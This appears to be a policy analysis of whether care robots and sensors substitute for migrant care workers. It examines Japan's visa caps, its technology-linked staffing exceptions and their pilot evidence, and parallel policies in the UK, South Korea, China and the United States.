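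Evidence that robots help keep workers is stronger, though still uncertain. About a third of managers said retaining staff was a problem. The subsidy method suggests that robots reduced this share by 26 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 50 points, but the simple comparison shows almost no difference. Actual turnover was lower in homes with robots, but not by enough to rule out chance. The panel study's lower quit rates and what is known about back pain and night work also suggest that robots help keep workers.

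Robots did not replace migrants either. Among homes with robots, 21% had hired foreign workers and 41% planned to, compared with 14% and 30% of homes without robots. Estimates using the subsidy method showed no sign that robots caused the difference, so it is more likely that the same kind of employer does both. Homes with a human resources manager, and homes that were raising pay to keep staff, were also more likely to buy robots. Vogt and Koenig, who study Japan's care sector, note that many facilities respond to the labor shortage in several ways at once.

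### What happened to three robots in one care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, and more than half of them used wheelchairs. Wright observed how staff worked before they had robots, how they used three different ones, and what happened once the robots were gone. His book about the project, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, came out in 2023.

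One of the robots was Hug, a lifting machine. Wright expected the care workers to be eager to use it because more than 80% of them had back pain, but they rejected it perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. He tells fellow anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that staff wanted to care for residents with their own hands. One worker said the machine moved residents around "like a piece of luggage."

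The other two were Paro and Pepper. Staff now had to clean, store, update and move all three robots. Wright argues that this pushed aside some of their skilled work, such as talking with residents and building relationships. He found that the robots raised the home's costs, and he says they "displaced rather than replaced" human labor. He learned from interviews at several other care homes and with robot companies that staff and residents had often stopped using robots within a few months.

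The staff accepted some other technology. They kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Wright blames the failures partly on engineers, who had little contact with care workers and treated care as a series of separate physical steps. Moving a resident from bed to chair looks like a single task to an engineer, but it also gives an aide a chance to talk with the resident and notice that she is in pain.

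Seven months of observation can reveal things that a survey misses, but Wright studied only one home, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere. He also looked mainly at how the robots affected staff. He did not count pressure ulcers, falls or injuries, and a resident who enjoyed Paro might have judged it differently from the aide who had to look after it. Eighty percent of staff had back pain, a serious problem that rejecting the lifting machine didn't solve.

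The unions' report relies on Wright and similarly concludes that Japan's experiments with care robots have had "little to no success" after nearly twenty years of policy. Florek adds that care workers rarely have a say in what engineers develop. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs and conditions, as robot makers have an interest in sales. Still, the report supports several technologies, including medical monitoring, help with mobility at home and better record systems. It mainly objects to machines meant to replace care workers in places where residents need a great deal of help.

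### How the surveys and the ethnography can both be right

The surveys mostly covered different machines from the ones Wright saw. More than half of the homes with robots in 2017 had monitoring systems, and these had the strongest link with staffing and care in the panel study. Wright saw a lifting machine, a robot seal and a humanoid robot, which all need a worker beside them, whereas a sensor can work while the aide is in another room. In both kinds of evidence, technology is more useful when it takes over checks, records or cleaning than when it comes between an aide and a resident.

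Economists and Florek may also be describing the same change in different terms. Economists find more staff in homes with robots and conclude that robots complement workers, while Florek cites the same result as evidence that robots fail to save labor. If someone has to fetch, charge and supervise a machine, a home may need extra part-time help, which would look like job growth in a survey. The economists can't distinguish this from a home that became a better place to work, because they don't know how the additional staff spent their time. Lower quit rates favor the economists' reading, but a home can become a better place to work and also need extra help with its robots.

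The 2017 survey counted a home as having adopted robots if it had any, even if it didn't use them. Wright's interviews suggest that some of those robots were kept in a cupboard. Unused robots can't reduce back pain, so part of the gap between homes with and without robots may reflect better management or more money. Technology has also improved. Wright began his doctoral research in 2014, the subsidy study describes 2017, and the panel study ends in 2022, when robots were more common and homes had more experience with them. Later devices may work better, and homes that were disappointed early on may have stopped buying.

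Wright argues that robots could make it easier to bring in migrant caregivers, because caregivers would need less language and cultural knowledge if machines took over talking, singing and exercise. This is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation of how robots might affect migration. Japanese care workers told him that a key reason foreign colleagues could not be fully accepted was that they were unfamiliar with traditional songs. At Sakura, residents sang karaoke often and had music therapy every week. The manager hoped Pepper could sing local songs, but staff could not choose what the trial model sang.

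## How have governments combined migration limits with care technology?

Japanese nursing homes with robots were also more likely to employ foreign workers, and the Japanese government has supported both. It has subsidized care robots since 2013 and has opened care work to foreigners in stages since 2017. In 2026 it planned to admit more care workers on its main visa while preparing an overall limit on foreign residents. The United Kingdom stopped recruiting care workers from abroad in 2025, South Korea admits very few on care visas, and China has hardly any foreign care workers.

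### Japan's subsidies

In 2012, Japan's industry ministry (METI) and health ministry listed the kinds of care device they wanted companies to develop. They revised the list in 2014, 2017 and June 2024. It now has 16 items in nine areas, according to METI's press release *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024). The three new areas are exercise to maintain physical function, eating and nutrition, and support for people with dementia. The ministries also changed "robot technology" in the list's title to "technologies," which suits a market where sensors and record-keeping software have spread much further than machines that touch people.

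Government support now covers more than the purchase of devices. In a decision of January 23, 2026, on foreign workers in care, the cabinet listed purchase grants, advice centers that it wants in every prefecture, and an office that helps developers bring devices to market. Since 2024, providers that use technology to keep improving their work have been able to claim a higher fee, which gives homes on fixed public payments some money for machines. Some providers have also been able to run with fewer staff per resident.

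The cabinet also cited a 2024 survey in which 70.1% of residential facilities used mat-type bed sensors every day. About three-quarters of providers used software to enter and share care records. Only 14.9% of homes had a monitoring robot in 2017, but a simple mat may not have counted as a robot then, so the real increase is probably smaller than the gap between 14.9% and 70.1%. Among providers, 49.4% said technology had lightened their daytime workload, and 44.6% said it had lightened their workload at night.

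### Japan's visas

In 2013, foreigners could enter Japan to do care work only under agreements with a few Asian countries. The government opened three more routes between 2017 and 2019, which suggests that robots had not filled the gap in care staff. A health ministry briefing from March 2026 gives the latest count for each route.

| Route | Opened | Who can use it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic partnership agreements | 2008 | Candidates from Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam for Japan's national care qualification | 3,004 (February 2026) |
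| "Care" residence status | September 2017 | Holders of the national qualification, who can renew without limit and bring their families | 13,949 (June 2025) |
| Technical intern training | November 2017 | Trainees, for up to five years | 20,065 (December 2024) |
| Specified skilled worker, type 1 | April 2019 | People who pass skills and language tests, usually for up to five years and without family | 65,505 (November 2025) |

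That makes roughly 100,000 people, or about 5% of Japan's care workforce, compared with 30% of direct care workers in the United States. The table leaves out foreigners who do care work on other visas, such as students and the spouses of Japanese citizens. The specified skilled worker program has grown fastest, from 19 care workers at the end of 2019 to 79,884 in June 2026.

Japan could probably recruit many more people this way. It held the tests in Japan and 13 other countries, and by January 2026 more than 160,000 people had passed each test. Since April 2025, the government has also let trainees and specified skilled workers provide care in people's homes, which it previously prohibited.

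Some of Japan's technology spending helps employers hire migrants. A 2025 supplementary budget set aside ¥120 million for pocket translators, multilingual record-keeping software and online training. The state pays half the cost of each project, and the prefecture and the employer pay a quarter each. Wright argued that robots might lower the language barrier for foreign caregivers, and the pocket translators are meant to do the same.

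### How Japan turns expected productivity into a cap

Japan caps the number of foreign workers in each of 19 sectors. The caps cover type 1 specified skilled workers and, from April 2027, trainees in a new program that will replace technical intern training. The immigration agency's calculation starts from the number of workers a sector will need by March 2029 and subtracts everyone it expects to find or do without. For care, the result is

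2,357,300 needed − 2,098,000 available − 47,100 saved by productivity − 51,500 extra domestic workers = 160,700 foreigners

The agency expects robots and software to cut the number of workers needed by 47,100, an estimate that assumes care will become 2% more efficient over five years. The estimate lowers the cap by the same number, whether or not the machines later reduce the need for workers.

The agency expects far more from productivity in other sectors. The bottom row below adds up its figures for all 19.

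| Sector | Shortage | Productivity | Domestic hiring | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 259,300 | 47,100 (18%) | 51,500 (20%) | 160,700 (62%) |
| Restaurants and catering | 256,000 | 157,700 (62%) | 43,000 (17%) | 55,300 (22%) |
| Industrial manufacturing | 683,700 | 330,900 (48%) | 33,600 (5%) | 319,200 (47%) |
| All 19 sectors | 3,099,500 | 1,328,300 (43%) | 539,300 (17%) | 1,231,900 (40%) |

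Across the economy, Japan relies slightly more on productivity than on migrants to close the gap. In care, after more than a decade of robot subsidies, it relies on migrants more than three times as much as on productivity.

The estimate of domestic hiring may be too high. The agency assumed that, without specified skilled workers or trainees, the care workforce would keep growing by about 10,000 people a year, the recent average by its account. The cabinet put average growth between 2019 and 2023 at about 5,000 a year. The two figures may cover different years or groups of workers, but if the lower one is a better guide, the shortage in care homes will be about 25,000 people larger than the cap allows for.

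Members of the government's expert panel raised a similar concern about productivity. They warned ministries against setting unrealistic targets and asked the government to check its assumptions against results before setting the next caps. In a 2026 follow-up paper, the immigration agency replied that it would look at actual results when preparing the caps that start in April 2029. It was still studying whether it could measure productivity the same way in every sector.

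### The halt on restaurant workers

Restaurants and catering, where the agency had expected large productivity gains, was the first sector to reach its limit in 2026. In January, Japan lowered the sector's cap on specified skilled workers from 53,000 to 50,000, as part of a revision that reduced the program's total from 820,000 to 805,700. The government said the smaller number was achievable through higher productivity, including more digital technology, according to Times of Oman's *Japan to overhaul foreign labour system with new 426,000 worker cap*.

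By the end of March, restaurants and caterers had 47,714 of these workers, or 95.4% of the cap, according to the immigration agency. On April 3 the agriculture minister, who oversees the sector, asked the justice minister to stop issuing new certificates (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan will Aufnahmestopp für ausländische Arbeitskräfte teilweise aufheben*). The January cut hastened the halt but was not its only cause, since the old cap would have left room for only about 5,300 more people.

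The halt affected restaurants outside the big cities most. In a survey of 113 companies by Mynavi Global, which helps foreigners find jobs in Japan and so has an interest in the visas, 44.1% of those outside six metropolitan prefectures said the halt had significantly affected recruitment, against 27.8% inside them. Some regional firms reported higher labor costs and had delayed opening new restaurants, according to *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Foreign workers already in the country had probably moved to cities, where pay is higher. Restaurants can buy ordering tablets and serving robots more easily than care homes can buy bathing machines, so if a shortage led quickly to automation anywhere, it should have done so in restaurants. The survey was about recruitment, however, and doesn't show whether restaurants automated.

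The halt also affected care homes, because the government counted their kitchen staff as restaurant workers. Catering jobs in places such as hospitals and care homes had 7.37 openings for every applicant, and the agriculture ministry warned that hospitals might be unable to serve meals suited to patients' conditions. In October the government proposed moving these kitchens, and school kitchens, into the food manufacturing category from April 2027. That category has a cap of 133,500 and was 76% full in July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026). Some panel members objected that the move blurred the purpose of the categories and that the government should first examine how many workers the kitchens need.

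When a cap threatened the feeding of patients, the government found a way around it within about six months. Hospital patients who need puréed food can't wait for a better kitchen robot, while restaurant customers can put up with a delayed opening.

### More care workers under an unchanged total

Care has come under similar pressure, though more slowly. In January 2026 the government cut the cap on specified skilled care workers to 126,900, from 135,000 in 2024. By October the health ministry expected the sector to exceed the new cap in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

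On November 13 the immigration agency presented a draft that would raise the cap on specified skilled workers in care to 146,900. It would also cut trainee places from 33,800 to 13,800, keeping the total for care at 160,700. According to a Japanese news report on the draft (日本時事新聞, *育成就労・特定技能の運用方針改正案、介護の特定技能枠2万人増 建設は除雪従事に条件*, 2026), all six employers the ministry interviewed preferred specified skilled workers, partly because they can start work immediately. The number of these workers in care grew by 26,332 in the year to March 2026. If it kept growing at that pace from June, it would reach 146,900 in early 2029, just before the caps expire.

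The new training program, which starts in April 2027, should bring people to the level of a specified skilled worker in three years. Trainees in care will have to stay with their first employer for two years before they can choose to move. The cabinet argued that residents with dementia do better with familiar staff, and that trainees would otherwise leave the countryside for better-paid jobs in cities. The rule helps rural care homes but makes it harder for trainees to leave a bad employer.

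### An overall limit, and the argument from AI

Pressure for a broader limit grew after the 2025 upper house election, when Sanseito, a party that campaigned on putting Japanese people first, took votes from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Sanae Takaichi then won the LDP leadership after promising to rethink policy on foreigners from scratch, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「バングラデシュから労働者10万人受け入れ」は否定されたが 高市首相の外国人政策で働き手が増える分野も* (2026). In January 2026 her government adopted a plan that makes permanent residence and citizenship harder to obtain. That month the Japan Innovation Party, an LDP ally, gave her a proposal to limit the number of foreigners as part of population policy.

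Japan's government wants to agree on a basic policy by the end of March 2027. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern*, describes the aim as deciding how many foreigners may live and work in the country. Tokyo Weekender reported in August that the options included a target or limit for foreigners' share of the population and caps on particular visas. Japan had about 4.3 million foreign residents in June 2026. More than half of the public still supported accepting more foreign workers that summer, although the share had fallen below 60% (Tuoi Tre News, *Support for more foreign workers in Japan falls below 60%*, 2026).

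Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for policy on foreign residents, backs such limits. In early November, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte* that she wanted to lower the cap on foreign workers in a special visa program in the long run, because AI would soon be able to take over many tasks. Nine days later, the immigration agency presented its draft to raise the cap on specified skilled care workers by 20,000.

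### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom opened its health and care visa to ordinary care workers in February 2022, when more than one in ten posts in English adult social care were vacant. Skills for Care estimates that employers in England recruited about 105,000 people from abroad in 2023/24. The visa tied workers to the employer who sponsored them, and some sponsors charged illegal fees or had no work to offer. From March 2024, new care workers could no longer bring partners or children, and recruitment from abroad fell to about 50,000 in 2024/25.

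On July 22, 2025, the UK government closed the visa to care workers applying from abroad. Those already in the country can switch to it until July 2028. Ministers wanted employers to hire British workers and migrants whose previous sponsors had lost their licenses.

In 2021, before it stopped admitting care workers from abroad, the government promised at least £150 million for digital technology in social care. The money supported electronic care records and sensors that detect falls. These can save some paperwork and night checks, but the government didn't present them as a replacement for migrant workers. Its main response was to raise pay, and it set aside £500 million for a national pay agreement from 2028, or about £330 a year for each of roughly 1.5 million care workers.

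Vacancies did not rise immediately after the visa closed, and England's vacancy rate fell to its lowest in a decade in 2025/26. But the visa was closed for less than nine months of that year, and most of the people recruited in 2022 to 2024 were still allowed to work. Vacancies can also fall either because employers fill posts or because they stop offering them. The figures show that care employers could manage a sudden stop in overseas recruitment after several years of heavy recruitment, which is much easier than managing without migrants.

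### South Korea

South Korea needs care workers more urgently than most countries, since the share of its population aged 80 and over will almost quadruple by 2050. In 2024 the Bank of Korea, the central bank, projected that care services would be short of 380,000 to 710,000 workers by 2032. Many foreign caregivers already work in the country. Most are ethnic Koreans from China, whose ancestry-based visas let them take many kinds of job. They are especially common at hospital bedsides, where families often hire caregivers themselves.

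The visa meant for elder care is much smaller. In 2024 the government began a two-year trial that lets foreign graduates of Korean universities work in care facilities if they obtain the national care certificate. The trial has 400 places a year, equal to less than 0.1% of the country's more than 600,000 certified care workers. Even if every place were filled each year, the visa would cover only about 1% of the Bank of Korea's lower estimate of the shortage by 2032.

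Public funding for devices has mostly gone to people living at home. Korea's long-term care insurance, which started in 2008, helps pay for equipment such as electric beds and wheelchairs, up to 1.6 million won (about $1,100) per person a year. In 2023 it began trials of newer products such as sensors that detect a wet diaper. Local governments have also given more than 10,000 talking Hyodol dolls to older people who live alone. The dolls remind people to take medicine and alert a social worker if the person stops responding.

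Korea has expanded care technology while restricting official care visas, but the technology has not made up for the restrictions. A doll can check whether someone is awake, but it cannot turn a hospital patient in bed at night as a caregiver does. Ethnic Korean caregivers who came on general visas have done more than the technology to meet the need for care.

### China

At the end of 2024, China had 310 million people aged 60 or over, 22% of its population. It generally doesn't issue work visas for ordinary care jobs. Families do most of the caring, and many paid aides in the big cities are middle-aged women from the countryside. For decades, this internal migration supplied Chinese cities with care workers, as immigration did for American cities, so the lack of foreign workers did not by itself make care labor scarce. Care labor is becoming scarcer now because the rural population is aging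 too.

The Chinese government's response relies heavily on machines. At the end of 2024, the Communist Party and the cabinet called for developing humanoid robots and AI for elder care. In June 2025, the industry and civil affairs ministries started a pilot program that pairs robot makers with care providers and runs until 2027. Companies that make robots for private homes must test them in at least 200 households. China also led the work on an international standard for elder-care robots, published in 2025.

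The pilots will not show whether robots can replace migrant workers, because China has few foreign workers to compare the robots with. They could still matter elsewhere, because China's 310 million older people offer developers a far larger market than Japan or Korea. A Chinese lifting robot that worked in ordinary apartments would soon be available to nursing homes in Osaka and Seoul.

### Did technology replace migrants anywhere?

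None of these four countries offers a clear case of machines doing the work of care workers whom the government had kept out. In Japan, which has the longest record, sensor use and the number of migrants rose together. British employers lost access to new recruits from abroad, and the digital records and fall sensors available to them cover a small part of the job.

Aging increases the demand for care, so a country may need more migrants even while each device reduces the number of workers required. Growth in both migration and care technology therefore does not prove that machines save no labor. If Japan's assumed 2% gain is real, care homes would need about 47,000 more workers without it, which is more than half the number of specified skilled workers in care in June 2026. The Japanese government has not yet compared this assumption with actual results.

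Japan's government began with care robots and a nearly closed border, then loosened its border policy. Nursing homes continued to have about four openings for every applicant after the robots arrived. In 2026, ministers planned to admit more of the kind of care worker that employers wanted, despite strong political pressure to admit fewer foreigners.

### Is the promise of automation justifying limits now?

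Japan's current migration caps rest partly on expected productivity gains. The formula subtracts 1.3 million workers that employers should be able to do without by March 2029, though the subtraction for care is modest. Planners have to make some assumption about productivity, and assuming no gains would remove one reason for employers to invest. But the caps limit hiring immediately, while the labor savings may come late or not at all, as restaurants found within three months.

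Onoda's argument is about a further reduction in the long run, which would require much larger productivity gains in care. For the care sector to do without any foreigners under the 2029 cap, productivity would have to save 207,800 workers (259,300 − 51,500), or 8.8% of all the workers needed. The official assumption is a 2% saving in five years. At that pace, reaching 8.8% would take more than 20 years, and the number of people who need care would keep rising during that time. AI could speed this up considerably, but better language models can shorten paperwork without helping aides with physical tasks such as lifting people.

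The choice of visa also fits her argument poorly. Specified skilled workers clean buildings, weld, harvest crops and wash patients. Software can already do much more of the work of engineers and office professionals, but their visa has no numerical limit, although the government is considering one. A policy that closely followed AI's progress would limit that visa first.

Even so, AI does not seem to be the main reason for the limits. The demand for them came from an election, public unease about foreigners who break rules, and a proposal about population policy, all before Onoda made her case in November. Britain closed its care visa because of exploitation and a wish to reduce immigration, without claiming that machines would replace the workers. Expected progress in AI makes a restriction easier to defend, because a minister can promise employers that they will need fewer workers by the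 time the cap affects them.

Japan's immigration agency plans to decide by March 2028 which data to use in setting the next caps, which will run from 2029 to 2034. If it compares the 47,100 care workers with the labor that care homes actually saved, ministers will know whether to lower the cap further or whether they have already lowered it too far.

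## Does a shortage of carers bring unready systems into use?

Japan set its migration caps on the expectation of labor savings. If those savings come late, care homes that are short of staff will have to manage with the workers and devices they have, including devices nobody has tested with so few people on duty. A system is unready until tests in its real setting have shown that it is safe and effective at the staffing ratio the home plans to keep. Deployment pressure is the push to use a system earlier or more widely than the evidence warrants because the fallback care is poor. Fallback care is what a person would get without the system, which may be care from a full staff, care from an overstretched one or no care.

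### How an empty post changes the comparison

In an invented example, one aide works the night shift on a ward and notices 95% of falls soon after they happen. The home can't fill the post reliably, and on half of all nights it is empty. On those nights, nobody finds a person who has fallen until morning, so overall the home notices 47.5% of falls in time. It then installs a sensor that alerts the next ward, and an aide from there comes to help after 68% of the falls on vacant nights. The share of falls that someone notices rises to

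0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 68% = 81.5%

This is a large gain from a mediocre sensor. But if the manager concludes that a ward with a sensor doesn't need a night post, the same sensor covers every night, and the share drops to 68%.

The manager may not see the loss, because 68% is still better than the 47.5% the home had before. The loss appears only in comparison with the 81.5% the home could have kept by continuing to recruit. A sensor alone does better than a post that is empty on more than 28% of nights (1 − 68/95).

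The outcome also depends on whether the 68% is right. If it came from the manufacturer's tests and the sensor works less well in this building, the results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Sensor brings help for 68% of falls | Sensor brings help for 40% of falls |
|---|---|---|
| Aide on half the nights, no sensor | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Aide on half the nights, sensor on the others | 81.5% | 67.5% |
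| Sensor every night, no aide | 68% | 40% |
| Aide every night, no sensor | 95% | 95% |

A poor fall sensor still helps when a care home adds it to its existing staff. It does harm only when it replaces an aide, because the home then notices fewer falls than it did before. So weak evidence can be enough to justify adding a device, but a home needs much stronger evidence to replace a person with one.

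Waiting for that evidence has a cost too. If someone falls every second night, about 45 people will fall on vacant nights during a six-month test, and the sensor would have brought help to about 31 of them. A fully staffed ward loses little by waiting, but a ward with nobody on duty loses a lot. A manager who installs the sensor early may be making the right decision for her residents. (The example leaves out the residents of the next ward, who are alone while their aide answers the alarm.)

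### Japan's rule for running a home with fewer staff

Japan allows some care homes to operate with fewer staff if they use technology. Residential homes that provide their own care, called "specified facilities" in Japanese law, must have at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care. Since April 2024, a home that makes advanced use of technology can apply to have 0.9 instead. For a home with 60 such residents, this lowers the minimum from 20 workers to 18.

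The health ministry's notice of March 2024 sets strict conditions. The home must have bed-exit sensors in every room, intercoms or a chat tool for all care workers on a shift, and record-keeping software. It must also divide up the work better, for example by having assistants serve meals and make beds. It must then try out the new arrangement for at least three months. During the trial the home keeps its normal staffing, but some of the workers are on standby in the building to help if the system fails.

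After the trial, the home has to pass four tests. Care workers must spend a larger share of their time on direct care, and their total hours and overtime must fall. Scores for residents' well-being and daily functioning must not get worse, nor must scores for workers' stress and motivation. A committee that includes frontline staff reviews the results, analyzes accidents and near misses, and considers regular rounds for residents at particular risk. The home also needs staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes in an emergency. It must repeat the tests every year, and it can't go below the staffing ratio it used in the trial.

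These conditions prevent much of what happens in the invented example. The trial requires full staffing, so a home that can't fill a post can't run the trial and use the vacancy to argue for abolishing the post. The conditions may also explain why so few homes have applied. By the end of November 2025, only nine homes, run by three operators, were using the exception, according to health ministry slides from December 2025. Japan has about 6,400 homes of this type.

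### What the pilots measured

The ministry based the rule on pilots in 17 homes, which it described in slides for an advisory council in November 2023. Twelve homes run by one operator went from 2.49 residents per worker to 2.88 over about five months. Five homes run by three other operators went from 2.73 to 2.86 over about two months. Only six of the 17 ended with more than three residents per worker, the point at which a home would need the exception, and the highest ratio was 3.30. Some staff in this first pilot were on standby in the building. Ten homes in a later pilot reached 3.14 at most. The new rule allows 3.33, slightly more than any home in the pilots reached.

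Part of the saving came from shifting work between colleagues. In the 12 homes, care workers' daytime hours fell to 76% of their earlier level. But the homes had moved chores such as preparing meals and making beds to a separate group of care workers, whose hours came to 17% of the earlier total. Counting both groups, daytime hours fell to about 94% of their earlier level, a saving of 6%. At night, when there was no separate group, hours fell to 87%, though the homes had also moved some night work to the day shift.

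Residents' well-being mostly held steady or improved in the first pilot, including in the two homes with the fewest staff per resident. In the second pilot, two of the five homes ended with more than three residents per worker, and residents' well-being scores shifted downward in both. The homes attributed some of the poor results to the short trials and to staff still learning to use the devices. The ministry also found no significant link between a home's staffing ratio and its residents' condition, its technology or its use of assistants. So a manager can't use the pilots to work out which kinds of home can safely run with fewer people.

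The first of the four tests measures the share of each worker's time that goes to direct care. Because each worker now has more residents, a home can pass while each resident gets less direct care. In an invented example, an aide spends 240 minutes of an eight-hour shift on direct care for three residents, or 80 minutes each. After the change she spends 250 minutes on direct care for 3.33 residents. The home passes because her share of time on direct care has gone up, but each resident gets 75 minutes.

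The pilot data suggest that this can happen. In six homes that joined in the 2024 fiscal year, direct care per worker rose 7%, from 233.8 to 251.1 minutes per eight hours of work. Residents per worker rose by about 9% on a simple average, so each resident probably got slightly less direct care. In one special nursing home, a type that takes people with heavier needs, direct care per worker rose 8% while residents per worker rose 11%. Three homes with a longer record did better. Their direct care per worker rose 11% and their residents per worker about 6%, although the two figures start from different dates.

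In those three homes, workers' spare time fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes per eight hours. The ministry's forms define spare time as working time in which staff can respond to unexpected needs. The ministry wanted staff to spend more of it on planned care, but aides also need it when somebody falls.

The comparison also covers only residents and workers who answered the survey both before and after the trial. It would leave out a resident who broke a hip and moved to a hospital, or an aide who resigned from exhaustion. Homes can also exclude a resident whose score fell for a reason clearly unrelated to the trial, and the home makes that judgment first. The committee has to look into accidents, but falls are not one of the four tests, so a home could pass all four even if more residents fell at night.

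Staff in the pilots were often positive about the devices. In the six new homes, the share of workers with weak stress reactions rose from 49% to 56%. In the special nursing home, some staff resigned or took leave and others caught influenza during the trial. Staff there said the devices had allowed them to keep care at the same level, and a manager said overtime had barely increased. This is the favorable version of deployment pressure, in which the technology helps a home cope after it loses staff for reasons unrelated to the technology, but the evidence for it is the opinion of a few people who worked there.

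Members of the advisory council disagreed about the rule. Some wanted technology to lead to lower staffing requirements, while others warned against treating that as its purpose. One member noted that some workers in the pilots had reported heavier burdens and exhaustion, and that averages hid large differences between homes. Another expected accidents to increase as the technology spread and asked for checks on both accidents and benefits. Several industry associations asked for looser staffing rules in return for using technology, while a network of community care providers urged caution.

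### Night shifts came first

The government had already relaxed the rules for night shifts in 2021. Traditional special nursing homes with shared rooms can cut their required night staff by a fifth if they have sensors on every bed and intercoms for everyone on duty. For 61 to 80 residents, the minimum falls from 3 workers to 2.4. Two must always be present, so the third would need to be there for less than four hours of a nine-hour night.

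The ministry had found that with sensors on every bed, the time staff spent per resident at night fell by an average of 25.7%, so a cut of 20% seems to leave a margin. In 2023 the ministry proposed the same relaxation for health facilities, which provide rehabilitation to older people, based on tests in six of them. One worker looked after a larger group than usual while a second stepped in when needed, and the ministry counted the second worker's help in the time required. It calculated that each night worker could look after 45.4% more residents on average.

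That average covers gains ranging from 12% more residents in two homes to 98% in another. If a home cuts its night staff by 20%, each remaining worker must look after 25% more residents, because 1 / 0.8 is 1.25. Three of the six homes had gains below 25%. In one home, the second worker had to help for 192 minutes of a 600-minute shift. The homes recorded their time over only five days, too few to include many nights on which two people needed help at once.

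A study of toilet visits provides even weaker evidence. Homes used a lifting device so that one aide could do a transfer that had taken two, and the ministry calculated that this saved nine minutes of staff time. It based the figure on 14 visits before the change and 15 after, by five residents. The saving may be real, but there were too few visits to show whether one aide with the device drops or injures people more often than two aides without it.

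### Cuts that need no permission

The exception's conditions protect residents only during the last part of a staff reduction. In 2023, specified facilities averaged 2.6 residents per worker, below the legal maximum of three. A home with 60 residents and average staffing therefore has about 23 workers. It can cut to 20 without a trial, a committee vote or new equipment, and needs the exception only to go from 20 to 18. Special nursing homes averaged 2.0 residents per worker, so they can cut a larger share of their staff before needing the exception.

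Deployment pressure probably has most effect when a temporary substitute for staff becomes permanent. For example, an aide resigns, the manager puts sensors in her corridor while looking for a replacement, and after a few months the home stops looking. No regulator has to approve the decision, and the manager may never have made it explicitly. There is no count of how often this happens. Staffing ratios alone can't show it, because staffing would also fall if the sensors saved enough work to make a replacement unnecessary.

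Official measures of success add to the problem. Japan's Digital Agency displays the staffing ratio on its *Field Productivity Dashboard* as one of the results of better productivity in care. But a home that loses five workers and can't replace them raises that measure just as much as a home that reorganizes its work to need five fewer. The government aims to change the ratio from its 2023 level by 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040. If the last target means 33.2% more residents per worker, the average specified facility would have about 3.5 residents per worker, more than even the exception allows today. That increase would also exceed the gain of about 23% in the OECD's hopeful scenario.

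The targets commit the government to thinner staffing before anyone has shown that it is safe at that scale. They are not orders to individual homes, however, and the ministry pairs them with goals for less overtime, more paid leave and fewer resignations.

### When the shortage itself lowers the standard

A shortage also puts direct pressure on staffing rules. A Japanese home that falls below its required staffing soon loses 30% of its fee. The average specified facility had about 41 residents in 2024 and brought in ¥9.6 million a month, according to health ministry slides from July 2026. A 30% cut would cost it up to ¥2.9 million a month, several times what a care worker earns.

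In a health ministry paper from March 2026, providers argue that the penalty dates from a time when workers were easier to find. They say it could drive homes out of business, and they ask for three or four months to fill a vacancy before the penalty applies. The request is reasonable, because a closure would leave residents without the home's staff. But a penalty this large gives a home with one vacancy a strong reason to want a lower staffing minimum, regardless of how well its sensors work.

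Japan's government is moving toward looser rules. In February 2026, its regulatory reform council listed wider use of the technology exception among the reforms to carry out, along with easier staffing standards under an expanded framework for special care services. A draft opinion on long-term care insurance from December 2025 has a chapter on flexible arrangements in mountainous and depopulated areas. Residents lose nothing if the council widens use of the exception by simplifying paperwork. But dropping the requirement for full staffing during the trial could let homes with vacancies qualify, and would remove the protection against replacing a person with an untested system.

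The United States has lowered its nursing home staffing standard without requiring any technology. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programs, ordered nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 2.45 from nursing assistants and 0.55 from registered nurses, and to keep a registered nurse on site at all times. The rule was due to take effect in three phases starting in 2026, and critics called it unrealistic during a national shortage of health workers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*.

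Republican-led states and industry groups sued over the Biden-era staffing standards, calling them an existential threat to nursing homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). A law passed in July 2025 barred the government from enforcing the standards until October 2034. CMS withdrew them in December 2025 in its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025).

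The older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day has returned, according to PALTmed, an American association for medical professionals in long-term care. A home can therefore go through the night without a registered nurse on site. Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* explains that the agency kept other parts of the 2024 rule. Homes still have to assess what staff their residents need, and states still have to report how much of their public funding goes to the workforce.

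HHS (2025), the agency's parent department, presented the repeal as a way to expand access to care in rural and tribal areas. The argument has some force, because a minimum doesn't create workers, and a rural home that can't meet it may close. But researchers had projected that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group that criticized the repeal. The average American nursing home already provided 3.8 hours of nursing care per resident per day, so the rule would mainly have affected the homes with the fewest staff. Care is worst in those homes, so almost any monitoring system would look like an improvement there.

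Japan requires a care home to show results before it can staff below the minimum. The United States has no federal minimum for staff hours per resident, so a home there can cut aides without installing or testing any technology, unless state rules prevent it. The repeal of the federal minimum is evidence that a shortage can lower staffing standards, but not that it has brought unready machines into use.

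### Why people agree to robot care

Surveys generally find that people are open to robots in care, but their answers depend on what alternative they imagine. In a poll by a Tokyo care provider, 13.1% of respondents said they would like robots to care for them, 71.2% would accept it if someone recommended it, and 14.7% were against it. *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers*, an article about the poll, gets its figure by combining the first two groups.

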